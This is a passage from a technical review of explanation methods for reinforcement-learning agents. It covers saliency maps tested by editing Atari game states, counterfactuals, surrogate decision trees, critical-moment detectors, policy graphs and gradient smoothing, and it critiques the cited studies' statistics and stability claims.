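Atrey and colleagues first looked at how researchers had used saliency maps of agents. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps as evidence about behaviour and made 46 claims in total. All 46 treated a highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further evidence.

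For two of those three claims, researchers changed what was on the screen. They added a pellet next to a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent ignored it and repeated its old moves. They turned a formation of ships upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. For the third claim, about the game Seaquest, researchers watched several more games and saw that the agent's submarine usually ran out of oxygen. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the 46 claims and supported none of the eight with an experiment.

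Some of the claims were too vague to test. One paper explained that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a fixed form for claims:

$$X\text{ is salient}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the agent has learned }R,\text{ which leads to behaviour }B$$

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top and destroy many bricks quickly. Saliency maps often highlight the area around a tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at it. In the fixed form, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ is the ability to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle to send the ball there.

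If this claim is right and the agent recognises tunnels, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. To test this, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of Atari-like games that a researcher can pause, edit and resume. After an edit, the program draws the screen by its usual rules, so the picture matches the new game state. They measured an object's saliency before and after the edit by averaging over a box around it.

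They used agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and made maps in three ways: using gradients, using the blur method, and covering whole objects with the background colour.

### Bricks, scores and enemies

The Breakout study shifted the wall sideways, which moved the tunnel. Saliency around the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, the study also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and it mirrored the whole scene. Saliency still depended on where the tunnel was. The study concludes that location confounds the apparent link between tunnels and saliency.

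This test checks the map, but not whether the agent aims at tunnels. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) tested the aiming in *Toybox*, using another agent. For each brick in turn, they removed the rest of its column, so that one more hit would open a tunnel. An agent that aims at tunnels should hit the last brick quickly wherever it is. Instead, the agent sent the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like. It cleared one central column very quickly and a few areas to the left of it less quickly, and took about equally long to hit each of the other bricks.

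The second study used Amidar, a maze game in which the player avoids enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player, which suggested that the agent was using the score to find its way. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. All four changes reduced the reward to some degree, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score over time changed little from the unaltered game.

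They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency:

| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

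Atrey and colleagues say the correlations are weak, which is right. They also write that all but one of the object-map correlations are statistically insignificant, but in their table of p-values only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. Neither version deserves much weight, because the researchers seem to have calculated the p-values as if 1,000 consecutive steps were independent. When an agent died, they also froze its reward and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which could by itself produce some correlation.

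The third study tested whether enemies become more salient as they approach the player, as they seemed to in the saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues measured the correlation between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured it again. A negative correlation means that closer enemies are more salient.

| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, normal play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
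|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit the reported p-value of 0.35.)

In the blur maps, all five enemies were more salient when closer during normal play, with p-values below 10⁻⁸. For these maps, Atrey and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that distance and saliency are not correlated and that people had imagined the pattern. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation disappeared for all but the first. This makes a better case for interventions than theirs, because the pattern was real but distance apparently didn't cause most of it. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, since they moved only enemies that were already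 salient.

### A stable map that misleads

Pong is the clearest case of a convincing importance map that leads people to the wrong explanation. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents learn to use this shortcut. The importance map of a high-scoring agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a human player would expect. But when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agent couldn't catch the ball.

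A noise test would probably not find this fault. A little noise leaves the ball and paddles in place, so the agent moves as before and the map can stay the same. The two explanations make different predictions only when the opponent's paddle is separated from the ball, and the test never separates them.

If the agent fails when the opponent's paddle is hidden, the cause might be the unfamiliar screen, because the agent has never seen Pong without an opponent. A second variation deals with this by freezing the opponent whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Every object still looks normal, but the agent can no longer infer the ball's position from the opponent's. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) use this variation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They read the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory and, when the ball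 is approaching the agent, overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

HackAtari contains more than 200 variations of Atari games, including one that shifts the shields in Space Invaders by only one or three pixels. Most of the variations should make the game easier or no harder. To check this, researchers had about 130 people practise one of 15 games and then play a variation of it. People scored higher on 13 of the 15 variations. Even IMPALA, the least affected agent, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them.

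Delfosse and colleagues identified the shortcut in Pong with the help of agents whose decisions people can read, so Blüml and colleagues overstate the case when they write that changing the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly. A fall in score shows only that the agent relied on something the edit changed. To judge a saliency map, a researcher still has to compare the edited object with what the map highlighted.

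### What a failed prediction shows

When a prediction fails, either the map or the person's interpretation of it may be wrong. In the Pong case, the map correctly marked the opponent's paddle. The mistake was to assume that the agent used the ball and paddles as a human would. The Breakout maps may be faithful too. If the agent relies on gaps in only one part of the wall, the saliency should change when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues assume that a learned policy "should be semantically invariant" to such moves, but a trained network need not treat left and right alike. Their experiment is evidence against the claim about tunnels, but it doesn't establish whether the map is faithful.

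The Amidar result is ambiguous for a different reason. Suppose an agent's margin for turning left over going straight is $0.5-0.01x$, where $x$ is the displayed score. At a score of 20 the margin is 0.3 and the agent turns left, while at 80 it is −0.3 and the agent goes straight. The gradient with respect to the score is correctly −0.01 in both cases. A map can therefore be correct even if it stays the same when the behaviour changes. The drop in reward in Amidar even supports the maps in one respect, because it shows that the agent depended on the displayed score.

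A game edit may also fail to change what the researcher intended. Tosch and colleagues warn that Amidar's enemies seem to follow fixed loops that the game stores as a table. If someone moves an enemy, the next step puts it back at the next position in the table, so the agent never has to deal with the new situation. Toybox offers other movement rules, including one that makes enemies chase the player. An edit can even produce an input outside the game's normal range. If an agent sees the last four frames, a moved enemy appears to have jumped across the maze, which doesn't happen in play.

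These tests also require access to a simulator. Tosch and colleagues had to write their own versions of three games, and few simulators of driving or surgery would let a researcher change one fact and nothing else. Atrey and colleagues note that editing the picture can sometimes make the same change, as with the bricks, but takes more work. They also advise against repeated interventions on agents with memory.

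A person also has to think of the right edit. They would hide the opponent's paddle only if they already suspected that the agent was using it as a shortcut. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes automatic detection of such shortcuts as still underexplored.

### Later tests on objects and concepts

The paper still shapes how the field regards saliency maps, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refers readers to it for a detailed analysis of their use. Beylier and colleagues respond to it most directly. They cite its finding that only 7 per cent of claims had experimental support, and they checked their own saliency totals for each object by changing the objects in the game.

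In Breakout, about 60 per cent of the saliency fell on the bricks for agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with A2C and PPO, another policy-gradient method. The researchers then changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{changed}}-r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

which is −1 if the agent scores nothing and 0 if it plays as well as before. It came close to −1 for DQN and QR-DQN and stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall above it, which affected a similar number of pixels, made no measurable difference to any of them.

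This is good evidence that saliency can predict which changes will hurt an agent, at least when researchers sum it by object and average it over many frames. Skill doesn't explain the difference, since QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO on the normal game. But the four algorithms fall into two families that differ in many other ways, so reliance on the bricks may not have caused all of the difference.

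*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun et al., 2026) automates the choice of edits to the game state. Its system, FAX, uses a language model to explain an agent's behavior in Crafter, an open-world survival game, and to split the explanation into separate claims. If one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it planned to gather iron, FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the agent again. It drops or rewrites claims that fail such tests.

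To score an explanation, the researchers have a language model derive from it five predictions of what the agent will do in edited game states, then run the agent to check them. Over 41 scenarios, 46 per cent of the predictions from FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 20 per cent for the best alternative. When the language model reflected on its draft without testing it, the figure was 18 per cent, so the gain came from the tests. Testing more than doubled the system's text processing. One weakness of the score is that each explanation is tested on different edits, so an explanation that makes simple claims may get easier ones.

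A test based only on the chosen action can also reject a true claim. If iron adds 1.5 to an action margin of 2, removing the iron leaves a margin of 0.5, so the action stays the same even though iron accounted for most of the margin. Recording the change in the margin would avoid this.

Other recent studies change concepts inside the agent rather than the game state. Their agents describe the state with a small set of concepts, then use those concepts to choose an action. For each of 500 Go positions, *Prism* (2026) replaced the concept the agent had assigned with five others, one at a time, and the agent's move changed in 69.4 per cent of the 2,500 cases. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrected some of the concepts in deliberately weakened agents. With its method for choosing the agent's concepts, the reward after correction was 87 per cent higher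 than with any alternative in the grid world MiniGrid, but only 4 per cent higher in Pong and 0.5 per cent higher in Boxing.

These experiments show that the concepts affect the action, which is a stronger result than a correlation, but they don't show that a concept means what its label suggests. Forcing a concept to a fixed value can also put the network in a state that never arises in play, much as unrealistic frames can. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), a team of agents that normally won every battle won none of ten when the researchers held one concept at 0, and only three when they held it at 1. Since both settings did harm, the team may have needed the concept to vary with the situation, or the fixed values may have put the network in such a state.

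## Counterfactuals, decision trees and critical moments

A counterfactual explanation starts with an action the agent didn't take and finds a state in which it would have taken it, whereas editing a game starts with a changed state and shows what the agent does. Counterfactuals, surrogate trees, lists of critical moments and policy graphs don't assign a score to every feature, so measures such as relative input stability can't be applied to them directly. Researchers have tested several of these explanations on trained agents, but mostly for faithfulness.

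### Counterfactual states

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a counterfactual as an input that is as similar as possible to the original but produces the desired outcome. Suppose an agent brakes whenever its margin for braking over coasting, $2s-1$, is positive, where $s$ is its speed on a scale from 0 to 1. At a speed of 0.8, it brakes. A valid counterfactual is that it would have coasted at 0.49. Further training then changes the bias from −1 to −0.9:

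| Speed | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 (brake) | 0.7 (brake) |
| 0.49 | −0.02 (coast) | 0.08 (brake) |
| 0.44 | −0.12 (coast) | −0.02 (coast) |

The agent still brakes at 0.8, but slowing to 0.49 no longer makes it coast. A speed of 0.44 would have been a more robust counterfactual, though further from the actual state. To stay valid under any increase in the bias up to $\beta$, a counterfactual must have a margin below $-\beta$. If the margin is linear with weights $w$, this adds $\beta/\lVert w\rVert$ (0.05 in the example) to the distance from the actual state.

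A durable counterfactual requires a larger change in speed when the margin changes more slowly with speed. An agent with the margin $0.2s-0.1$ brakes at the same speeds as the first agent did before the change. But for a counterfactual to stay valid after the same increase of 0.1 in the bias, the speed would have to be below zero, so this agent has no durable counterfactual.

The failure at 0.49 may not be a fault in the explanation, because the agent's behaviour changed there and the old counterfactual correctly described the old policy. A counterfactual involves two states, so a researcher who wants to hold behaviour constant has to check the agent's action in both. The closest counterfactuals lie just past the point where the action switches, which is where a small change in the weights is most likely to alter the action.

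If two agents take the same action in every state, their nearest counterfactuals are identical, because these depend only on the actions. For example, the two cart agents with very different gradients both switch actions when $s_1$ reaches zero. However, a method is guaranteed to find the same counterfactuals for both agents only if its search is exact. Gajcin and Dusparic explain that methods for classifiers usually minimise a loss that combines properties such as the desired prediction and similarity to the original. A search that follows the network's gradients may stop at different states for two agents that act alike.

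Noise in the state causes another kind of instability. Suppose a driving agent steers straight while its position in the lane is between −0.5 and 0.5. At 0.01 the nearest counterfactual is just past 0.5, and at −0.01 it is just past −0.5. A step of 0.02 moves the counterfactual from one side of the lane to the other. The distance to the nearest counterfactual is much steadier. If $d(s)$ is that distance and the agent takes the same action in both states, then

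$$|d(s)-d(s')|\le\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

because a counterfactual for one state is also a counterfactual for the other.

*STACHE* (2025) combines minimal counterfactuals with a "robustness region" for agents in discrete environments. This region is the connected set of states around the current one in which the agent takes the same action. In the lane example, it would run from −0.5 to 0.5. Every state in the region has the same robustness region, so noise that stays inside it can't change that part of the explanation, although the minimal counterfactual can still change abruptly. The search is exact and needs only the agent's actions.

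During training, competent policies tended to develop narrow regions for actions that need precision, such as pickups, and broader ones for general navigation. A narrow region therefore does not always indicate brittleness, since a taxi should pick up a passenger only where the passenger is. The regions describe how much the state can change under the current weights, so a user would have to recompute them after further training.

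Research on counterfactuals that survive retraining has mostly dealt with classifiers, for decisions such as loans. Gajcin and Dusparic write that counterfactuals are rarely applied to reinforcement learning, and argue that the definition for classifiers can't be transferred directly because agents act in sequence and have goals and plans. An agent's counterfactual can also fail because of randomness in the environment. If someone tries to bring the braking agent to a speed of 0.49 and misses by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02, the speed ends up above 0.5 about 31 per cent of the time. Aiming for 0.44 reduces this to about 0.1 per cent, and the extra distance also protects against changes in the weights.

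### Surrogate trees

A surrogate tree imitates the agent through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. A program usually builds the tree by trying every possible question, keeping the one that best separates the agent's actions, and repeating this within each of the two resulting groups. The top question applies to every state, so people read it as the agent's main consideration.

When two features carry nearly the same information, a few training states can decide which one comes first. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are such a pair. Suppose a program has 1,000 recorded states and picks the question that predicts the most moves correctly. It then receives ten more states in which only the opponent's paddle predicts the move:

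| Top question | Correct in 1,000 states | Correct in 1,010 states |
|---|---|---|
| Is the ball above the agent's paddle? | 920 | 920 |
| Is the opponent's paddle above the agent's? | 918 | 928 |

The top question switches from the ball to the opponent, although the accuracy of the best question falls only from 92.0 to 91.9 per cent. The groups below the top question now contain different states, so all the later questions can change too.

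Two decision trees can choose the same action in every state and still give different explanations. Suppose an agent moves up when $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both positive, and otherwise stays. Tree A tests $s_1$ first and tree B tests $s_2$ first. In the state (−1, −1), tree A explains staying only by "$s_1$ is not positive", and tree B only by "$s_2$ is not positive". Either reason is sufficient, but each tree shows only one of them.

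A more accurate tree isn't necessarily more stable. Gajcin and Dusparic describe work by Coppens and colleagues on the Mario AI benchmark, in which deeper trees earned more reward but had longer decision paths that were harder to understand. Questions deep in a tree are also chosen using less data. If 100,000 states are spread evenly across a tree with ten levels of questions, each of the 1,024 end points gets about 98.

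Some decision trees imitate an agent's Q-values instead of its actions. Gajcin and Dusparic cite linear model U-trees, which have a linear model at each leaf. Adding the same constant to every Q-value would change such a tree but not the agent's actions.

Stability across training samples is easy to test by fitting the tree to several fresh sets of games and reporting how often each feature comes first, how much the paths for the same state overlap, and how often the trees match the agent's actions. The match with the agent's actions matters because a stable tree can still misrepresent the agent's behaviour. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) write in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that explanations from extracted policies are often inconsistent with how the agent behaves.

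### What VIPER verifies

VIPER, the method marked for robustness in the survey by Qing and colleagues, turns a neural policy into a decision tree over several rounds. It first fits a tree to the moves the network makes in some games. It then has the tree play, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, and fits a new tree to the enlarged dataset. After the last round, it keeps the tree that plays best.

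Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama also made some states count more than others. For a greedy agent, a state's weight is the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

A tree therefore learns most from states with a large gap in value between the best and worst moves. This helps it play well, but it also makes the tree depend on more than the agent's actions. Two networks that always choose the same move can have different gaps, which weight the states differently and may change the tree's first split.

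They then verified three properties of their trees' behaviour: correct play in a simplified version of Pong, stability in Cart Pole, and robustness in Atari Pong. In control engineering, a stable system stays near its target, which in this case is an upright pole. Robustness means that the tree takes the same action in every state within some distance of a given one. Computing that distance is much easier for a tree than for a neural network, because each leaf of the tree covers a box of states.

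None of them ensures that the tree is stable as an explanation. In the state (0.01, −1), for example, the small tree A follows the path "$s_1$ is positive, $s_2$ is not, so stay". The nearest state in which it would move up is a distance of 1 away, so the action is very robust. Yet lowering $s_1$ by 0.02 changes the path to "$s_1$ is not positive, so stay". The verification also doesn't cover what would happen if someone refitted the tree to other games.

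If a decision tree replaces the network as the deployed policy, its decision path is exactly how it chose the action, so faithfulness is no longer a concern. Refitting the tree then produces a new policy, which may choose the same actions by different rules. If the tree only explains the network, proofs about the tree don't carry over to states where the network acts differently.

### Critical moments

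Some explanations identify the moments of a game that mattered most. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a rule that marks a state as critical if the gap between its highest and lowest action scores exceeds a threshold. VIPER uses the same gap as a weight. With scores of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.15, the gap is 0.47, although the action margin between the top two scores is only 0.02. At a threshold of 0.45 the state is critical, but noise that narrows the gap by 0.03 would make it non-critical without necessarily changing the chosen action.

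Other methods rank moments by the value of the state. Reward shaping can change this ranking without changing how the agent plays. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that a value function tends to give similar values to consecutive states, so a little noise could easily reorder them.

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), took a different approach and trained a second model to predict the final reward from a recorded game. A recurrent network and a Gaussian process (a statistical model of how data points vary together) first turn each game into one number $F_t$ per time step. For continuous rewards, the predicted reward is then

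$$\hat y=\sum_t w_tF_t$$

and the weight $w_t$ is the importance of step $t$. The weights are the same for every game. If step 140 is important, it is important in all games, whatever happens at that point.

To measure faithfulness, Guo and colleagues replayed a game up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, made the agent act randomly during that run, and let it finish the game normally. If the run has length $l$ in a game of $T$ steps, and the final reward changes by $d$ out of a largest possible change $d_{\max}$, the score is

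$$\log\frac{l}{T}-\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

A low score means a short run had a large effect. For example, a run covering a tenth of the game that causes the largest possible change scores $\log 0.1\approx-2.3$. EDGE had the best scores in Pong and in two contests between simulated robots, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend. Cheng, Wu and colleagues later adopted this measure but describe higher scores as better, so readers can't compare the published values directly.

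Guo and colleagues tested stability by adding Gaussian noise to the continuous features of recorded games, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the largest range of values. They divided the change in the explanation by the size of the noise and averaged the result over ten draws. EDGE scored 0, the best possible result, in every game.

This result follows from the design, because noise in one game can't affect weights that are the same for every game. Any constant explanation gets a perfect score on such a test. When Guo and colleagues replaced the constant weights with a small network that adapts them to each game, the explanation became less stable and slightly less faithful. In Pong, two of the competing methods scored 0 as well. The test also added noise to the recordings without checking what the agent would have done in the noisy states.

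A more informative test would be to refit EDGE to a new batch of games from the same agent and compare the top-ranked steps. Guo and colleagues estimate a single value for each weight and leave the uncertainty of the explanation to future work.

StateMask also trains a second network, but this one intervenes during the game. At each step, the mask network either lets the agent act or replaces its move with a random one. It is trained to replace as many moves as possible while keeping the agent's total reward the same. The steps it leaves alone are the critical ones. In Pong, these are mostly the moments when the ball approaches the agent's paddle. While the ball travels away, the agent can move at random without reducing its reward.

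Cheng, Wu and colleagues tested StateMask on agents in ten environments, using 500 games per agent and three random seeds. With the mask on, the agents' total reward differed from normal by 5.17 per cent on average, and by 14.98 per cent at most, in the card game DouDizhu. StateMask had the best faithfulness scores in all ten environments.

The closest thing to a stability test was training the mask with five settings of the weight that encourages it to replace more moves. In Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, faithfulness barely changed. But this doesn't show that the masks picked the same steps, because different steps can have equal effects. Attacking a StarCraft II agent at the top 30 per cent of steps, as ranked by each of four methods, lowered its win rate by exactly 97 percentage points every time.

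Two equally correct masks can also mark different steps as critical. Suppose an agent can dodge an obstacle at step 10 or step 11, and one good move is enough. A mask can replace the move at step 10 and leave step 11 alone, which marks step 11 as critical, or do the reverse and mark step 10. Both masks preserve the reward, and which one emerges may depend on the random seed. Cheng, Wu and colleagues mention a related limitation of StateMask, which may miss important steps whose good and bad effects on the reward cancel out.

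To test for this, a researcher could train several masks for the same agent and calculate the share of top steps that two masks have in common. Choosing steps at random gives an overlap of 10 per cent if each mask marks a tenth of the game and 40 per cent if each marks four tenths. The researcher could sensibly count adjacent steps such as 10 and 11 as a match, since to a viewer they are the same moment.

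The attack results give some reason to run such a test. Guo and colleagues made agents act randomly at the 30 steps that EDGE most often found critical, and the win rate fell by 65 percentage points in Pong and 35 in You-Shall-Not-Pass. When Cheng, Wu and colleagues used EDGE to attack 10 per cent of the steps, the win rate fell by 63 points in Pong but only 3 in You-Shall-Not-Pass. Attacking 30 per cent of the steps lowered it by 12 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass. The two studies' results for that game could differ because of the set-up, but also because different steps were chosen as critical.

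The survey by Cheng and colleagues also covers AIRS, which uses a neural network to estimate how much each state in a game contributes to the final reward. Because each explanation is specific to one game, AIRS can't get a perfect stability score by returning the same steps every time.

### Policy graphs

A policy graph summarises a whole policy as a graph whose nodes are groups of similar states and whose arrows show which actions the agent takes in each group and where they lead. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build such graphs so that users can understand a decision in the context of what the agent is likely to do next.

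Grouping states differently can change the graph even if the policy stays the same. Suppose an agent turns left when it is less than 2 metres from a wall and otherwise goes straight. If one node covers distances from 0 to 2 metres, its arrow for "left" has a probability of 100 per cent. If the clustering program moves the boundary to 3 metres and the agent visits all distances equally often, the probability drops to 67 per cent. The graph then makes the agent seem inconsistent near walls.

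In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) compare graphs of an agent with and without an attack. They build on CAPS, an earlier method that clusters up to 500 time steps of play, and add estimates of the expected reward and the risk of breaking a safety rule to each node. They record 500 episodes of normal play, find the riskiest states, and record another 500 episodes in which an adversary chooses some of the actions in those states. Users then compare the two graphs to find weaknesses in the policy.

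Since the attack changes what the agent does, the comparison tests whether the graphs are sensitive to changes in behaviour, not whether they are stable. In a navigation task, the graphs correctly predicted 63.4 per cent of the normal agent's actions and 42.8 per cent of its actions under a 50 per cent attack. With so many wrong predictions, some differences between the graphs may reflect a poor fit instead of the attack. Shefin and colleagues also write that the error in the risk estimates is below 33.5 per cent even under attack, but in their table this holds for only one of three agents with added safety measures. The error was 43.1 per cent for the attacked agent without such measures.

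In a user study, 70 to 90 per cent of participants who saw the xSRL graphs could tell which of two attacked agents had a safety mechanism. This suggests that the graphs show large differences in behaviour, although participants had also watched videos of the agents.

To judge smaller differences, a researcher needs to know how much two graphs of the same undisturbed agent differ. With 500 time steps spread evenly over ten nodes, each node gets 50 visits. The estimate for an arrow with a true probability of 0.3 then has a standard error of about 0.065, so two graphs of the same agent could easily differ by 0.18 on that arrow. Consecutive steps resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. Shefin and colleagues generated five graphs for each agent, enough for a rough comparison, but they report only the average accuracy.

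They also don't calculate a distance between graphs. One option is to keep the same nodes for both and compare the actions. If $\nu(B)$ is the share of time spent in node $B$, and $p$ and $p'$ are the action probabilities in the two graphs, the distance is

$$D=\sum_B\nu(B)\cdot\tfrac12\sum_a\bigl|p(a\mid B)-p'(a\mid B)\bigr|$$

which runs from 0 for identical actions to 1 for completely different ones. Keeping the nodes fixed separates changes in the policy from changes in the clustering. To test the clustering itself, a researcher can rebuild the nodes from a second recording of the same agent and count how often two states that shared a node before still share one.

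## Ways to make explanations more stable

Averaging an agent's gradients over noisy copies of a state makes its saliency maps more stable without changing the agent, although it can hide a feature that decides the action. Developers can also train the agent so that its scores vary more smoothly, but this produces a different agent. A verification program can prove that certain features were enough to produce an action, though the proofs take a lot of computation. Researchers have tried all three methods on agents, but they mostly measured things other than the stability of the explanations.

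### Averaging the gradient over noise

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues published in 2017, adds Gaussian noise to the state many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. If the noise $z$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every feature, the explanation is

$$e_\sigma(s)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\bigl[\nabla Q(s+z,a)\bigr]$$

In the sine example, a tiny ripple in the margin made the gradient for feature 2 swing between 1 and −1. Averaging the margin's gradient multiplies that swing by $e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}$. At the state (1, 0), the averaged gradients are:

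| $\sigma$ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.011 |

The ripple repeats every 0.063, so the noise has to cover a good part of one cycle before feature 1 ranks first.

If the length of the gradient never exceeds $L$, the averaged explanation can change only by a limited amount:

$$\lVert e_\sigma(s+\delta)-e_\sigma(s)\rVert\le\frac{L\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}$$

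Each of the two explanations averages gradients over a bell curve centred on its state. Where the curves overlap, both averages contain the same gradients with the same weight, and these cancel when one explanation is subtracted from the other. Any difference comes from the parts that don't overlap, which shrink as $\sigma$ grows.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) states this result with $2\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$, but that limit seems too low. The gradient of $|x|$ is always −1 or 1, so $L$ is 1. Its averaged gradient has a slope of about $0.8/\sigma$ at zero, which is above the paper's limit of $0.5/\sigma$.

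The limit doesn't depend on the number of features, but it is useful only for small steps. Two gradients of length at most $L$ can't differ by more than $2L$, so the limit adds nothing once $\lVert\delta\rVert$ exceeds $2\sigma$. It can also be far above the real change. Between the first two states of the sine example, the limit is 0.53 at $\sigma=0.03$, while the averaged gradient changes by 0.011. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) likewise finds that SmoothGrad has a lower limit than the plain gradient only if $\sigma$ is large enough, and that protecting a larger neighbourhood takes more noise.

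The improvement shows up in some measures but not in others. For the step from (1, 0.0314) to (1, 0.0157), averaging with $\sigma=0.03$ lowers the local Lipschitz value from 64 to 0.7. The RIS stays at 2 because the gradient for feature 2 still falls by 100 per cent, even though it starts out tiny.

The average also has sampling noise. In the sine example with $\sigma=0.03$, the gradients for feature 2 vary between copies with a standard deviation of about 0.7. An average over 20 copies has a standard error of 0.16, which is larger than the gradient for feature 1, so feature 2 would still rank first about half the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 1,250 copies.

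Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues prove that the number of copies needed grows with the square of the desired precision, but only with the logarithm of the number of features. In their experiments, the explanations converged with far fewer copies than the proof requires, and fastest when $\sigma$ was small. More noise makes the ideal average more stable but harder to estimate.

They also prove that SmoothGrad gives, in expectation, the same explanation as a simplified LIME that draws its copies from the same Gaussian noise and weights them equally. For a score $f$, both assign feature $i$ the value

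$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}\bigl(f(s+z),\,s_i+z_i\bigr)}{\sigma^2}$$

This formula needs only the agent's outputs, so it also works for agents whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, such as a fully quantised network or a decision tree. The proof doesn't cover LIME's default version, which first sorts each feature into bins.

### What the averaged map describes

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. This average equals the gradient of the averaged score, so SmoothGrad correctly explains a smoothed version of the policy. The explanation can mislead where the smoothed policy and the real one would act differently.

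In the variant of the sine example where the agent's margin at (1, 0) is only 0.005, feature 2 matters most to the choice, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.03$ still ranks feature 1 first. At (1, −0.0157), the agent takes the other action but the smoothed margin is positive, so the map describes a policy that would have acted differently. A researcher can detect this mismatch by averaging the agent's scores over the same noisy inputs that SmoothGrad uses and checking that the average favours the agent's action.

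Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied this trade-off for classifiers. They define the fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed map and the plain one, and prove an upper bound on it proportional to $\sigma\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of input features. This error measures closeness to the plain gradient, which isn't the same as faithfulness to the policy. In the original sine example, the smoothed map is far from the plain gradient because smoothing removes a feature that has no bearing on the choice.

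By stability, they mean that a map changes little when someone replaces one training example and trains the network again. Their upper limit on the change is proportional to

$$\sigma^{-1/(1+\beta c)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how sharply the slope of the training loss can change and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. They describe this as an improvement by a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the exponent makes it weaker. If $\beta c$ is 1, doubling $\sigma$ divides the limit by 1.4 instead of 2. They also trained networks on two separate parts of the ImageNet collection, and the smoothed maps of the same test picture were considerably more alike than the plain ones. This supports smoothing against changes in training, but says nothing about noise in the input.

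Ye and Farnia recommend maps close to the plain gradient for debugging an error and more stable maps for discovering general patterns. An engineer investigating why one robot crashed would therefore want little smoothing, while a researcher studying what successful agents rely on could accept more. Ye and Farnia also mention a method by Woerl and colleagues that averages out the randomness of training, which requires training several networks. If applied to agents, this method would describe a group of agents rather than the one in use.

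### Smoother networks

Another remedy is to remove the curvature that makes gradients unstable, for instance by replacing each ReLU with its smooth version, softplus. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* credits Dombrowski and colleagues with first proving that this makes gradient maps more stable.

As before, a softplus with a larger $\beta$ follows the ReLU more closely (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the training limit). For the single unit $\max(0,\,s_1-0.5)$ and a step from 0.499 to 0.501, the effect is:

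| Unit | Change in gradient | Shift in output at the kink |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Softplus, $\beta=1000$ | 0.46 | 0.0007 |
| Softplus, $\beta=100$ | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.005 | 0.07 |

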